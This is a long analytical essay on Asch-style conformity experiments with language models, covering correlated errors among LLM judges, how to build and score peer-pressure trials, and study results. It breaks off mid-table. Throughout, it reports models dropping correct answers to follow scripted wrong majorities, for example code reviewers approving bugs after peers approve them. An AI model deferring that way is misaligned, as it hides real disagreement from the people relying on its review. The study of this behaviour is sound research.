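The n votes count as n independent votes if the reviewers' errors are unrelated, and as one if their errors are identical. In *Nine Judges, Two Effective Votes*, Kohli (2026) applied the formula to nine models from seven families. The models read 1,000 pairs of sentences and decided whether the first implied the second, contradicted it or did neither. Their errors had an average correlation of 0.39, so the nine judges were worth 2.2 independent votes, and five would have been worth 1.96. All nine were wrong on 51 pairs, compared with an expected number below one if their errors had been unrelated. When the nine were unanimous, they were right 90.9 per cent of the time, compared with the 99.99 per cent expected from independent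 judges.

The correct answer in this experiment was whatever most of 100 people had chosen, so a model that read a sentence more literally than they did counted as wrong. Some of the shared "errors" may therefore be shared readings of ambiguous sentences. But Kohli estimated that differences in difficulty, measured by how much the people disagreed, explained only about 7 per cent of the panel's shortfall in accuracy. Adding judges barely helps, as *How Many Humans Are 32 LLM Judges Worth?* (Li, Yu and Li, 2026) used 32 models on the same kind of task and still got only about two effective votes.

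Newer models are more accurate but not more independent. Hossain, Yousefi and Lim (2026), in *Agreement Overstates Evidence*, asked GPT-5.6-sol, Claude Opus 5 and Grok 4.5, from three different companies, to pick the better of two responses in 400 test cases. Each was right 91 to 93 per cent of the time, but their errors had a correlation of 0.56, so the three judges together provide only as much information as 1.41 independent votes. The errors of frontier models had a correlation of only 0.07 with those of small open-weight models, and mixing six frontier judges with five small ones doubled the effective number of votes, from 1.9 to 3.8. But a judge can be independent simply because it makes many mistakes that the others don't, and the mixed panel's majority was right 91.5 per cent of the time, compared with 93.3 per cent for the three frontier models.

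Judges from different model families make somewhat less correlated errors than judges from the same family. *SynthAVE* (2026), which used 21 judge configurations to check product data for online shops, found an error correlation of 0.53 within families and 0.34 between them. Even so, the judges amounted to only 2.6 effective votes.

If the five peers in the worked example were worth 1.96 votes, the reviewer's chance of being right would be about 37 per cent instead of under 1 per cent. With three peers worth 1.41 votes, it would be 56 per cent, and the reviewer should keep its answer by a narrow margin. These figures are rough, because the formula describes how much averaging reduces the variation in a panel's error rate, and Hossain and colleagues warn that it doesn't predict how often the majority is right. The formula can also overstate the evidence in a unanimous verdict. In *Double counting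 in LLM evidence fusion*, Shao, Rezaei and Kamali (2026) calculated the exact Bayesian weight of three agreeing reports from one source, each right 65 per cent of the time. At a correlation of 0.3, the three are worth 1.70 independent reports, but the formula gives 1.88.

When Kohli's panel is unanimous, it is right 90.9 per cent of the time. Those odds of 10 to 1 are barely better than the 9 to 1 of a single reviewer who is right nine times in ten. If that reviewer's errors were unrelated to the panel's, it would have a nearly even chance of being right when all nine panel members disagreed with it.

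The reviewer may also share errors with its peers, which changes what it should infer from a disagreement. If a peer makes every mistake the reviewer makes and some others, the peer is wrong whenever the two disagree. Yet a model may find such a peer especially convincing. *Evidence Integration in Large Language Models* (2026) reports that models adopt another system's wrong answer more often when they already found that answer plausible.

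### Whether Asch's subjects were being rational

Asch's controls got 0.7 per cent of the critical comparisons wrong, so a subject's odds of being right about a line were about 142 to 1. Suppose seven people name a different line, and he believes that they are honest and have judged independently. Even if he thinks each of them is right only 80 per cent of the time, his odds of being right fall to 142 × (1/4)^7, or about 1 to 115. If their eyesight is as good as his, two of them are enough to outweigh him. By this standard, the subjects who defied the group reasoned badly.

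Read the Sequences' *Asch's Conformity Experiment* makes a case for the conformers by citing the mathematician Robert Aumann's theorem that honest Bayesian reasoners must agree if they start from the same assumptions and know one another's probability estimates. The essay recommends that a subject say which line looks right to him and add that he has no reason to trust his eyes over everyone else's. This answer would also stop a cascade, because later speakers would learn what he saw as well as what he concluded.

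The essay then gives several reasons to doubt that Asch's subjects were reasoning this way. One is that conformity hardly rose with more than three opponents, although 15 honest witnesses should be much stronger evidence than three. A commenter in *Seq Rerun Asch's Conformity Experiment* replies that the larger group may not be much stronger evidence if the witnesses influence one another.

The levelling-off of conformity as the majority grows is compatible with good reasoning, and so is defying the group. Several people with good eyesight almost never make the same obvious mistake independently. After the first few answers, the subject must therefore decide whether he has misjudged the line or whether something, such as a trick or a misunderstood instruction, has misled the whole group. Hearing more people give the same answer does little to help him decide. If he thinks a common cause of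 error is about as likely as a slip of his own, roughly 0.7 per cent, he should be undecided however many people contradict him.

The essay also cites the sharp fall in conformity when one other person dissented, which counting witnesses alone cannot explain. Subjects may have suspected that the majority's answers had a common cause. That could explain the fall, because a second person who sees what the subject sees is unlikely to have made the same mistake.

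A stronger objection is that Asch's subjects made about two-thirds fewer errors when they wrote their answers than when they said them aloud. They had the same evidence about the lines in both cases, so evidence alone probably does not explain most of the spoken errors. The errors they still made in writing may well have been warranted.

Mercier and Morin reviewed experiments in which people answered privately and tried to be accurate, and found that participants usually gave their own opinion too much weight relative to the majority's. A model that deferred less than people do would therefore not necessarily be reasoning better.

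### What the target model needs to know about its peers

*Epistemic Sybil Resistance* (2026) proves that the peers' answers alone cannot determine how far a reviewer should change its judgement. Suppose two peers, each right 80 per cent of the time, both report no bug. The chance that they are right is 80 per cent if the second copied the first, but 94 per cent if they worked independently. The reviewer reads the same two answers in both cases, so no rule that uses only those answers can be correct in both.

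Some Asch trials put the model in this position. In the basic version of *LLMs Trust Their Own* (2026), the prompt lists seven participants who all answered C and asks for the target model's answer. It gives no information about their accuracy or how they reached their answers. A model that switches to C may be treating them as seven competent, independent judges, in which case the switch is warranted. The trial still measures how the model responds to unexplained agreement, but it can't show whether the model reasoned badly.

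To judge the target model's reasoning, a tester must tell it how often each peer is right on questions of this kind and that the peers are reporting honestly. The tester must also specify whether the peers judged separately or saw one another's verdicts, and how much their errors overlap, including whether they are copies of the same model. For a yes-or-no verdict, the prompt should include the share of cases in which the answer is yes. The tester can estimate the target model's own reliability from its solo answers. To turn the worked example into a test, the tester shows the target model the same five verdicts twice, once saying that the peers worked independently and once saying that four of them repeated the first. The model should change its answer in the first case and keep it in the second.

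*How Overconfidence in Initial Choices and Underconfidence Under Criticism Modulate Change* (Kumaran, Fleming and colleagues, 2025) compared how much models changed their confidence after advice with the change that Bayes' rule requires. The models chose between two possible latitudes for a city, then learned what another, fictitious model had answered and how often it was right. When Gemma 3 12B, a small Google model, could not see its first answer, opposing advice changed its confidence about 2.6 times as much as it should have. Supporting advice changed its confidence by about the right amount.

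Gemma changed its answer after opposing advice 39 per cent of the time when it could see its first answer, and 85 per cent of the time when that answer was hidden. A tester therefore has to decide whether to show the target model its solo answer, and should do the same in every trial. The Bayesian calculation treated the advice as independent, even though the prompt described the adviser as trained on exactly the same dataset, which suggests shared errors.

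Shao and colleagues also disclosed the dependence. Their prompts gave six reports from two sources, the starting odds, the accuracy of each report and the process that linked reports from the same source. Claude Opus 5.5 and GPT-6.1 Sol weighted the reports almost exactly as Bayes' rule requires. Two smaller models ran with reasoning switched off and were less accurate. Claude Haiku 5.5 counted three identical reports from one source as 2.9 reports, though together they were worth only one. GPT-6 Luna mostly gave the reports too little weight and stayed close to the starting odds.

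Telling a model to count each source only once is a common precaution against double counting, but it made Opus and Sol less accurate when the reports were independent, because it led them to discard good evidence. The task was abstract, and the models had no earlier answer of their own to defend. Still, it shows that these two models can do the arithmetic, so if either follows five peers that the prompt describes as copies of one another, the cause is probably something other than an inability to do the arithmetic.

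## How to build and score an Asch trial for a language model

An Asch trial for a language model compares a prompt that includes scripted peers with one that doesn't. The peers should be the only difference, but adding them also makes the prompt longer, names one of the options several times and, in some designs, gives the model a second chance to answer. Any of these can change the model's answer, so the tester needs controls for them.

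### Choosing questions and finding the solo answer

The tester starts with questions that the target model reliably gets right alone. For a code reviewer, these could be short programs, some with planted bugs. If the model can't find a bug alone, approving the code after four other reviewers approve it is no evidence that the model deferred to them. *LLMs Trust Their Own* drops every question that the target model fails alone, and Bellina, De Marzo and Garcia (2026), in *Conformity and Social Impact on AI Agents*, keep only images that the model judges perfectly without peers.

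A single right answer does not show that a model is reliable. A language model assigns a probability to each possible next word or word fragment and normally draws one at random, so the same prompt can produce different answers. Suppose a model is right about a certain program 60 per cent of the time. It has a 60 per cent chance of passing a one-answer filter, and a 40 per cent chance of being wrong on the next attempt even if its peers' answers have no effect on it. Models differ a lot in consistency. *Do LLMs Change Their Minds Like Humans?* (2026) reports that, across three runs of a persuasion experiment, GPT-5.5 gave the same judgement every time in 89.8 per cent of cases and MiniMax-M2.5 in 58.5 per cent.

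A tester can remove the randomness by making the model always choose the most probable word, which is called greedy decoding. But a greedy answer looks the same whether the model gives it a probability of 51 or 99 per cent. With an open-weight model, the tester can read the probabilities directly, as Hu and Qu (2026) did in *Most LLM Conformity Needs No Speaker*. Companies that host frontier models usually don't reveal these probabilities, so the tester has to ask each question many times and count the right answers. Twenty right answers out of 20 are still compatible with an error rate as high as about 14 per cent, while 100 out of 100 lower that limit to about 3 per cent. It is also safer to use one batch of answers to choose the questions and another to measure the baseline, because the model will do worse the second time on questions that passed the filter partly by luck.

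A strict filter leaves mostly easy questions. That makes the trial more like Asch's, but the result applies only to work that is easy for the model.

### Writing the prompt

Next, the tester writes the peers' answers. For a critical trial, the tester can pick a wrong option at random or choose a plausible one. Hu and Qu mostly used the wrong option that the model had rated most probable. When they picked one at random, the model changed slightly fewer answers.

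In *LLMs Trust Their Own*, the peers answer with only a letter, while in *Easier to Mislead Than to Correct* (Qu, Fu and Hu, 2026) they have names and use phrases such as "I am leaning toward (D)." Varying the wording keeps the result from depending on one phrase. The peers in a basic trial should not give reasons. If they did, the model might be responding to a good argument. If the tester also wants to know whether deference was warranted, the prompt must describe the peers' accuracy and independence.

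The order of the options matters because models tend to favour certain positions or letters. *Whose Facts Win?* (Schuster, Gautam and Markert, 2026) presented every pair of conflicting claims in both orders. With more than two options, the tester can draw a set of random orders and use the same set with and without peers, so any position bias affects both conditions equally.

The tester must then decide whether the model sees its solo answer. *LLMs Trust Their Own* presents the question and the peers' answers in a new conversation, without the solo answer. This resembles a sequence of reviewers, where the model has no earlier verdict to defend. Qu and colleagues kept the solo answer in the conversation, so to conform, the model had to abandon an answer it had already stated, as it would in a discussion. The two designs can give very different rates, as Kumaran and colleagues' test of Gemma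 showed, so the controls must use the same design as the critical trials.

The rules on whether the model may reason before answering should also be the same in every condition. In *LLMs Trust Their Own*, letting models explain their reasoning before answering cut conformity from 13.3 to 6.7 per cent.

Asch used neutral trials partly to win his subjects' trust. A model that starts each trial afresh can't build that trust unless the tester includes earlier rounds in the prompt. But neutral trials still show whether adding the peers' answers confuses the model. In Hu and Qu's experiment, which used six small models, 24.8 per cent of answers that had been right became wrong after six numbered people all gave the right answer. These errors clearly didn't come from following the majority, so some of the models' errors on critical trials probably weren't deference either.

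Finally, the tester varies the number of peers, starting with one. Each extra peer normally adds another line that names the wrong option, which makes it hard to separate the effect of more peers from the effect of more text. Qu and colleagues partly addressed this by always showing six peers and varying how many gave an answer, while the rest said they were unsure.

### Asking again without peers

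Because answers vary by chance, the tester has to ask the question again without any peers. If every trial starts a new conversation, the tester can simply collect a second batch of solo answers. If the solo answer stays in the conversation, the tester needs a follow-up message, whose wording can affect the next answer. *Toward a Graded Measure of Belief Stability in Large Language Models* (2026) uses both a plain request to answer again and the question "Are you sure about that?", which hints that the answer was wrong. *Modeling and Predicting Multi-Turn Answer Instability in Large Language Models* (2025) includes a follow-up that tells the model it is wrong and then rewords the question. Messages that express doubt are useful for studying how models react to it, but only the plain request is a fair baseline for peer influence.

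When Hu and Qu asked their models to double-check and give a final answer, 10.3 per cent of right answers became wrong. When they instead added six neutral reminders, such as an instruction to review the question carefully, the figure was 19.7 per cent, even though the reminders mentioned no answer or peer. Peers who say they are unsure can have a similar effect. When all six peers did so in Qu and colleagues' experiment, the four models changed 25.3 per cent of their answers on average, and two of them changed about 44 per cent.

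### Showing the wrong answer without a speaker

A model may also move towards an answer simply because the prompt contains it. To test this, Hu and Qu let the model answer once, then inserted six lines stating "The answer is X" without indicating who had written them. In other conditions, they attributed the same answer to numbered people, to named peers chatting about the question or to a panel of expert professors. They used six open-weight models with between 1.5 and 9 billion parameters and questions from seven standard tests.

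The table shows how often right answers became wrong when every inserted line was wrong, and how often wrong answers became right when every inserted line was correct.

| Text before the second answer | Right answers that became wrong (per cent) | Wrong answers that became right (per cent) |
|---|---|---|
| Plain request to answer again | 10.3 | 7.6 |
| Six neutral reminders | 19.7 | 9.6 |
| Answer with no speaker | 66.5 | 63.1 |
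| Answer from numbered people | 57.4 | 55.5 |
| Answer from named peers | 66.8 | 63.4 |
| Answer from an expert panel | 79.4 | 78.4 |

An answer attributed to numbered people had less influence than the same answer with no speaker. Someone who had compared only the numbered-people condition with the plain request would have found a difference of 47 percentage points and probably called it conformity. Only the expert panel clearly added to the effect of the unattributed answer, by 12.9 points.

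Hu and Qu found that the models were not just copying a letter. The error rate fell to 15.2 per cent when the lines named an option that didn't exist, but stayed at 65.9 per cent when each line worded the wrong answer differently. The effect also persisted when the researchers hid the options and let two of the models answer freely. In that test, 75.4 per cent of right answers became wrong, but a plain request to answer again had already changed about 49 per cent, so the effect of the lines themselves was much smaller than 75.4 per cent.

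Hu and Qu call the effect of an unattributed answer the "speaker-free floor" and recommend subtracting it when measuring a speaker's influence. The subtraction is useful, but "floor" is misleading because answers attributed to numbered people had less effect than unattributed ones. An unattributed answer may look like a correction or an answer key, which would deserve more trust than an anonymous person's opinion. In a smaller test with two of the models, one unattributed line changed 91.6 per cent of right answers, while six changed 74.7 per cent. If repetition alone moved the models, six lines should have had more influence than one. In another test with these models, describing the text as an unrelated random string reduced its influence from 97 to 52 per cent. So the models were partly treating the lines as evidence, although a model that judged evidence well would have ignored a random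 string.

Schuster and colleagues separated repetition from the number of sources in a different way. They gave 13 open-weight models conflicting tables of facts about invented people, places and organizations. One table came from a government agency and the other from a social-media user. Adding an identical table from a second user shifted the models' probabilities towards the users' version by an average of 34 percentage points. Repeating the first user's table instead shifted them by 30 points. When the researchers named both users above a single table, creating a majority without repetition, the shift was 6 points.

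The models could not have known these invented facts, so they had no right answer to abandon and this was not an Asch trial. Still, the result suggests that listing five agreeing peers on five lines may mostly measure the effect of the five lines. Neither study included a frontier model.

### A majority that is right

To test whether peers can correct the model's mistakes, the tester can give it a majority that is right. The tester needs questions that the model gets wrong when it answers alone, so the ones that the first filter removed are worth keeping.

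Qu and colleagues concluded that models are easier to mislead than to correct. A unanimous wrong majority raised the share of right answers that became wrong from 15.6 to 62.9 per cent. A unanimous right majority raised the share of wrong answers that became right only from 32.7 to 51.5 per cent. They note that questions a model has already failed are probably harder, and that the peers gave no explanation that could help the model.

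The choice of baseline also explains much of the gap. The lower figures come from a mixed group, in which three peers gave the right answer and the other three each gave a different wrong one. The right answer already had the most votes, so the models had received much of the available help before the other three peers also gave it. Hu and Qu tested the same four models and two others on the same questions, but their baseline was a plain request to answer again, with no peers. Against that baseline, the models were about as easy to correct as to mislead. Numbered people who were wrong increased errors by 47.1 points, and numbered people who were right increased corrections by 47.9 points.

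### Scoring the answers

The wrong-deference rate is the number of questions on which the model switches from a correct solo answer to the majority's wrong one, divided by the number it answered correctly alone. If the model switches to a different wrong answer, the question stays in the denominator but doesn't count as deference. *LLMs Trust Their Own* uses this rule and leaves out replies that contain no recognizable answer. Hu and Qu's harmful revision rate counts a switch to any wrong answer, so the two rates are not directly comparable.

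The correction rate is the fraction of questions the model answered incorrectly alone that it then answers correctly when the majority is right.

The conformity shift measures how much more often the model chooses the majority's answer when it sees the majority. If s₀ is the share of solo answers that match the answer the peers will give, and sₙ is the share that match it when there are n peers, the shift is

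Δₙ = sₙ − s₀.

This measure doesn't require the majority's answer to be wrong. Its upper limit depends on how often the model chose that answer to begin with. A model that already chooses it 41 per cent of the time can shift by at most 59 percentage points, so a tester should also report the starting share.

Suppose the target model answers 180 questions correctly when asked alone. It switches to the majority's wrong answer on 27 of them, so its wrong-deference rate is 15 per cent. When the tester only repeats the question, the model switches to that same wrong answer on 9, or 5 per cent. The net rate is therefore 10 percentage points. With so few questions, the margin of error is about six points either way, if the two sets of answers are independent.

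Now suppose that 21 of the 180 answers (11.7 per cent) change when the tester shows the wrong answer without attributing it to anyone. The wrong answer alone then accounts for 6.7 of the 10 net points, and attributing it to peers accounts for only 3.3. A report that gives only the 15 per cent figure makes the peers look more than four times as influential as they are.

The 180 questions also cannot be variations on one another. *Who Convinced Whom?* (2026) warns that 610 scenarios in its dataset are variations on only 156 originals, and recommends grouping the variants of each original in statistical tests. If a model gives in on one version of a question, it will probably give in on the others, so counting each version separately makes the margin of error look too small.

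Other studies score changes differently. *Do as We Do, Not as You Think* (2025) proposed reporting a conformity rate together with an independence rate. *It's Not Always Sycophancy* (2026) counts every switch from the model's first choice to a suggested alternative, whether or not the first choice was right, because a model doesn't have the answer key when it decides. This works for studying how uncertainty affects switching, but the rate combines switches away from right answers with switches from one wrong answer to another. *Who Convinced Whom?* notes that researchers can use questions with no reference answer to study how opinions spread and persist, but that agreement on such questions is not evidence of accuracy.

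### A trial with six frontier models

Rajasekaran and Vasileiou (2026), in *A Quantitative Approach to Asch Conformity in Frontier Large Language Models*, asked a few questions hundreds of times. They tested GPT-6 Sol, GPT-6 Luna, Claude Sonnet 5.5, Claude Opus 5.5, Gemini 3.8 Flash and Gemini 4 Argon in October 2026. Asch's task was easy for people, so they chose one that would be as natural for a language model, filling in a missing word. They wrote ten sentences in the style of an American college-entrance test. In one, a surgeon remained "______" despite the chaos in the emergency room.

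Each target model first filled in each blank 100 times without seeing any options. The words it wrote at least five times counted as its preferred words. Another model, GPT-5.6 Terra, then suggested words that the target model had never written for that sentence. Some were close in meaning to the target model's most frequent word, some moderately close, and some distant.

The researchers then turned the sentences into multiple-choice questions. Each offered two of these words and two fillers that were also far in meaning from the model's favourite. The model answered each question 100 times alone and 100 times at each group size. In the group trials, it first read that one, two, five or ten other participants had all chosen the non-filler word it had chosen less often alone. Every trial was a new conversation, and each condition used the same 100 random orders of the options.

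The table shows the average conformity shift with ten participants when the model's favourite word was one of the pair. The last column counts questions with a statistically significant increase at any group size.

| Word paired with the model's favourite | Shift (percentage points) | Questions with a significant increase |
|---|---|---|
| Another preferred word | 49 | 31 of 36 |
| Near in meaning | 30 | 38 of 60 |
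| Moderately close | 24 | 28 of 60 |
| Far in meaning | 0 | 0 of 60 |

A single participant shifted the choice between two preferred words by 22 points. For every type of question that showed a shift, the average shift grew with the number of participants up to five, then changed by less than three points. Fillers made up only 583 of nearly 198,000 answers, so almost all of the shift was between the two words in the pair.

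Averages hide some abrupt changes. GPT-6 Sol never chose "spectacular" over "breathtaking" for a view from a summit in 100 solo answers. It chose "spectacular" nine times after one participant had chosen the word and 99 times after two had. The shift between preferred words also differed by model. With ten participants, it was 33 points for Claude Opus 5.5 and 73 for Gemini 3.8 Flash.

On two questions, a model moved significantly away from the participants' answer. Claude Sonnet 5.5 described a gallery as "deserted" rather than "empty" 43 times in 100 when it answered alone, but only twice when five or ten participants had all chosen "deserted". The conformity shift is negative for this kind of movement, whereas a count of changed answers would have mixed it with conformity.

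The researchers gave the participants the word the model had chosen less often in the solo condition, but they didn't repeat that condition to check for chance variation. If a model is indifferent between two words, the less popular one will get about 46 of 100 answers on average. Its expected count in another 100 answers is 50, so it appears to gain four points even without participants. This is far too small to explain a shift of 49 points, but a second solo batch would have measured it. The experiment also lacks a condition that presents the word without participants, so it can't show how much of the shift depends on who chose the word and how much on the word appearing again in the prompt.

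### Whether the task has a wrong answer

For most of the pairs that produced a shift, neither word is wrong. For example, a surgeon can remain calm or composed. Rajasekaran and Vasileiou call the participants' word a "distractor", but they mean only the word the model chose less often. The original test would have set a correct answer for each sentence, but they did not. A model that moves from "calm" to "composed" has not replaced a correct answer with a wrong one, so the experiment can't measure wrong deference on these questions.

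Such a move may even be reasonable. The task was to give the most appropriate response, and which word is appropriate depends partly on what other people would write. Ten people's choices are good evidence of that, whereas in Asch's line task, people's choices don't affect which lines match.

The words far in meaning are the closest equivalent to Asch's wrong lines, because most of them contradict the sentence. For example, it makes no sense to say that the surgeon remained "hysterical" despite the chaos, or that someone climbed a mountain because of stories about an "obstructed" view. On these questions the average shift was zero, even with ten participants, whereas some of Asch's subjects accepted lines that were wrong by seven inches.

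Three increases towards a far word were significant. All three were on questions where the other option was a moderately close word, and the model had written neither word itself. GPT-6 Sol and GPT-6 Luna both moved from "sparse" to "full" for the gallery. "Full" contradicts the sentence, but "sparse" would give "almost sparse", which is odd English. Gemini 3.8 Flash moved from "unstable" to "reinforced" for a bridge whose supports were "badly ______", and "badly reinforced" makes good sense. No model clearly abandoned an obviously right answer in these three cases.

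Rajasekaran and Vasileiou's conclusion that all six models conform is true if conforming means moving towards the group's answer. But if it means accepting an obviously wrong answer, as a reviewer does when approving an obvious bug, the same data show almost complete resistance. The data do not show how the models would respond to a plausible wrong answer, which is a more realistic danger in code review. Testing this would require sentences with one defensible answer and a tempting alternative.

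The researchers associate movement between a model's preferred words with informational influence, and movement towards words it had never written with normative influence. They use these terms only to label the two settings and do not claim that a model feels social pressure. Even as labels, the terms fit poorly, because a model may never write "collected" in 100 attempts and still rate it as a good choice when it appears on a list. If the model then follows ten participants who chose that word, it may well be treating their answers as evidence. Normative influence should be easiest to recognize when the group is plainly wrong, since evidence is then a poor explanation for agreement, but the models did not move on those questions.

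A shift between acceptable answers could still cause problems in a review pipeline. Suppose five reviewers rate a bug as minor or moderate, and both ratings are defensible. If each works alone, a split vote shows the company that the case is borderline. If the fifth reviewer sees four matching ratings and adopts them, the company sees unanimous agreement and can't tell that the case is borderline, even though no reviewer has made a mistake.

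## How majority size, task difficulty and dissent change a model's answer

The October 2026 test of six frontier models came two years after the first detailed studies of conformity in language models. Those early studies used older, mostly smaller models and lacked some controls that later researchers added.

### Two early studies

Zhu, Zhang and colleagues (2024), in *Conformity in Large Language Models*, tested four open-weight models with 7 to 9 billion parameters. They took factual questions that each model answered correctly alone and put each one in a dialogue where one to nine participants had already given the same wrong answer. The models gave that answer more often as the number of participants grew. Opinion questions showed the same pattern. When the participants gave random wrong answers instead of agreeing, adding more of them barely affected Llama-3-8B's accuracy, so the dialogue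 format alone did not cause the errors.

Zhu and colleagues were also the first to link conformity to a model's uncertainty. When answering alone, models were more confident on the questions where they never conformed, however many participants disagreed, than on those where they conformed at least once. Llama-3-8B also conformed more in academic subjects where it was less accurate, with a correlation of −0.78 across 57 subjects. Lucky guesses may explain part of this, since more of a model's right answers in a hard subject are guesses, and almost any change to the prompt can change a guess.

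Confident wording from the participants increased conformity in all four models. Hesitant wording lowered it in Llama 3 and Gemma 2 but raised it in Mistral and Qwen2. Every model conformed less after instruction tuning, the training that turns a text predictor into an assistant. This is some evidence against the idea that models follow their peers because developers have trained them to be agreeable.

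*Do as We Do, Not as You Think* introduced BenchForm, a set of 3,299 multiple-choice questions that mostly require reasoning, and tried it on 11 models. Each model answered alone and then after six scripted peers, in four arrangements:

- Correct Guidance: the peers all give the right answer.
- Wrong Guidance: the peers all give the same wrong answer.
- Trust: the peers are right on five earlier questions, then wrong on the one that counts.
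- Doubt: the peers are wrong on five earlier questions, then right on the one that counts.

On average, the largest model in each of five families changed 23.5 per cent of its right answers to wrong ones under Wrong Guidance, 31.3 per cent under Trust and 47.2 per cent under Doubt. The study calls all three figures conformity rates, but the Doubt figure does not measure conformity, because the peers' final answer was right and a model that gave up its own right answer was moving away from the majority.

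Even the Wrong Guidance rate is hard to interpret, because nobody asked the models the same question again without peers. Llama3-70B lost 14.7 per cent of its right answers under Wrong Guidance, yet *Do as We Do, Not as You Think* reports that its overall accuracy changed by only 2.2 percentage points. It must have gained roughly as many right answers as it lost. Following the peers can't explain those gains, because every peer was wrong, so many of the losses were probably ordinary variation too.

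Larger models were usually better at resisting wrong peers. Under Wrong Guidance, where the peers gave wrong answers, Qwen2-7B gave up 95.3 per cent of its right answers, compared with 28.9 per cent for Qwen2-72B. But when the peers were right, Qwen2-7B corrected 98.7 per cent of its wrong answers, while Qwen2-72B corrected only 56.1 per cent. Llama3.1-70B was the most resistant to wrong peers, at 9.2 per cent, but accepted just 12 per cent of the corrections. Choosing a reviewer by the Wrong Guidance rate alone would therefore favour a model that rarely accepts correction when it is wrong.

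Later work added the missing controls. Hu and Qu, for example, simply asked the model to answer again. Bellina and colleagues went back to using pictures, whose difficulty they could set exactly.

### Majority size

Bellina and colleagues tested 12 open-weight models with between 3 and 34 billion parameters. Each image showed a reference in the middle and two candidates, A and B. The model had to choose the line of the same length as the reference, the square of the same colour or the box with the same number of dots. The researchers kept only images for which a model, working alone, gave the right letter a probability of 1. Two of the smaller models never reached that probability with lines or dots, so the researchers tested them only on colours.

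For each model and task, the researchers used 100 such images. They listed up to ten wrong answers from other participants, in varied wording, and measured the probability that the model would choose the wrong letter. In most models this probability kept rising up to ten participants, and in some it came close to 1. A few of the larger models levelled off at three or four participants, as Asch's subjects had. Confusion can't explain the highest rates, because a confused model choosing between two letters would be right about half the time.

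These curves may partly reflect repetition of the wrong letter. Zhu and colleagues tried to reduce conformity by replacing the separate answers with one sentence stating that all the earlier participants had given a certain answer, and conformity fell. The sentence contains the same information about the group, so a model that was only weighing the evidence should have conformed just as much.

Group size has little effect when a question is very easy. *Exploring Prosocial Irrationality for LLM Agents* (Liu, Zhang and colleagues, 2024) asked seven models two-option questions, such as which country New York is in, after telling them that everyone else in the room had chosen the wrong answer. The models gave the wrong answer between 0 and 7 per cent of the time with seven other people in the room, and no model's rate changed by more than four points with 49. The frontier models Rajasekaran and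 Vasileiou tested also did not follow the group, even one of ten participants, when its word clearly didn't fit.

### Harder questions

Bellina and colleagues made the colour task harder by bringing the two colours closer together. They prepared 50 images at each of ten difficulty levels and, for each level, added up a model's conformity over all group sizes. In Qwen2.5 32B, difficulty and conformity had a rank correlation of 0.97, which means that harder images almost always produced more conformity. A rank correlation compares only the order of the results, so it doesn't measure how much more conformity they produced.

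A good reasoner should also defer more on hard questions, because its own answer is weaker evidence there. But when these models worked alone, they were certain of their answers on every image, even the hardest. Difficulty should therefore have made no difference if they were weighing the participants' answers against that certainty. The probability a model assigns to its answer when working alone is evidently a poor guide to how easily other answers can change its mind.

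Bellina and colleagues also looked for a direct effect of confidence but found no consistent one. Some models conformed less when they were more confident, others conformed more, and across all the models only difficulty predicted conformity. This seems to contradict Zhu and colleagues, but the image experiment was a weak test of confidence because its filter had removed every image about which a model was unsure. The researchers also measured confidence by the raw score a model gives the right letter before converting scores into probabilities. That score means little by itself, because the probability depends on the difference between the two letters' scores. Zhu and colleagues compared answers with a wider range of confidence but did not separate confidence from difficulty.

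Conformity is also linked to difficulty in text tasks. For each of its 12 models, *LLMs Trust Their Own* ranked nine tasks by how hard they were for the other models. The models tended to conform more on the harder tasks, with an average correlation of 0.48. Larger models were much more accurate when answering alone, and the study concludes that size reduces conformity mainly by making the tasks easier.

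A small medical experiment shows how task difficulty can be confounded with other factors. Hadar Shoval, Gigi and colleagues (2025), in *A controlled trial examining large Language model conformity in psychiatric assessment*, gave GPT-4o three tasks with increasingly uncertain answers. The model had to match circles, identify a brain tumour in a scan and judge a child's emotional state from a drawing of a house. It did each task ten times alone, ten times after five wrong answers from peers and ten times after a mixture of right and wrong answers. The table shows how many of the ten answers were correct.

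| Task | Alone | After five wrong answers | After mixed answers |
|---|---|---|---|
| Circles | 10 | 5 | 8 |
| Brain scans | 10 | 4 | 10 |
| Children's drawings | 10 | 0 | 0 |

The results for circles and scans differ by only one answer, so only the drawings clearly stand out. The experiment doesn't show that uncertainty alone caused that result, because the peers' label changed along with the task. Hadar Shoval and colleagues called them participants for the circles, doctors for the scans and psychiatrists for the drawings. Hu and Qu found that models defer more when the speakers are called experts.

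The drawings also have no answer that anyone can check independently. The researchers treated an expert consensus as the correct diagnosis. Agreement among five psychiatrists on a different diagnosis is good evidence about what experts think, so GPT-4o may have been right to follow them.

### One correct dissenter

When Asch gave his subjects a truthful partner, they made about a quarter as many errors. The evidence is mixed on whether the same is true of models. If it is, adding one reviewer likely to disagree could be an easy way to protect a review pipeline from conformity.

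The most encouraging result comes from the image experiment, where Qwen2.5 32B conformed much less on the colour task when a fifth of the listed answers were right, and hardly at all when half were. Bellina and colleagues conclude that the model was responding to social disagreement and that the effect was not just an artefact of the prompt, but their data don't establish this. When a right answer replaces a wrong one, the prompt also contains one more instance of the right letter and one fewer of the wrong letter, so a model that simply tended to repeat letters would behave the same way.

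*LLMs Trust Their Own* found no such protection on average. Seven participants answered before the target model, and when the fourth switched to the right answer, the wrong-deference rate went from 13.3 to 14.1 per cent, a change within the range of chance. However, large and small models differed. The next table shows the wrong-deference rate, in per cent, as more of the seven participants give the right answer.

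| Size of target model | None right | One right | Two right | Three right | Four right |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 3 to 4 billion parameters | 27.8 | 29.2 | 25.2 | 15.2 | 3.5 |
| 7 to 14 billion | 10.4 | 13.5 | 11.5 | 6.0 | 2.9 |
| 27 to 72 billion | 7.1 | 6.0 | 4.3 | 1.3 | 0.3 |

The four largest models all conformed slightly less when one dissenter gave the correct answer. Five of the other eight conformed more, Qwen2.5-7B by nearly ten points. The smaller models mostly kept following the wrong answer until it was close to losing its majority, as they would if they were counting votes.

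Liu and colleagues found that a dissenter backfired in five of their seven models. They replaced one of the seven wrong answers with either "do not know" or the right answer. These are the percentages of wrong answers to questions that every model could answer alone:

| Model | All seven wrong | One does not know | One is right |
|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-4 | 0.0 | 0.0 | 0.0 |
| GPT-3.5 | 0.0 | 1.2 | 2.6 |
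| Mixtral 8x7B | 1.0 | 7.0 | 36.2 |
| Mistral Medium | 0.9 | 4.3 | 7.7 |
| Claude 2 | 5.1 | 6.1 | 5.8 |
| Claude 3 Opus | 0.3 | 0.1 | 0.1 |
| Gemini 1.0 Pro | 7.0 | 16.6 | 19.1 |

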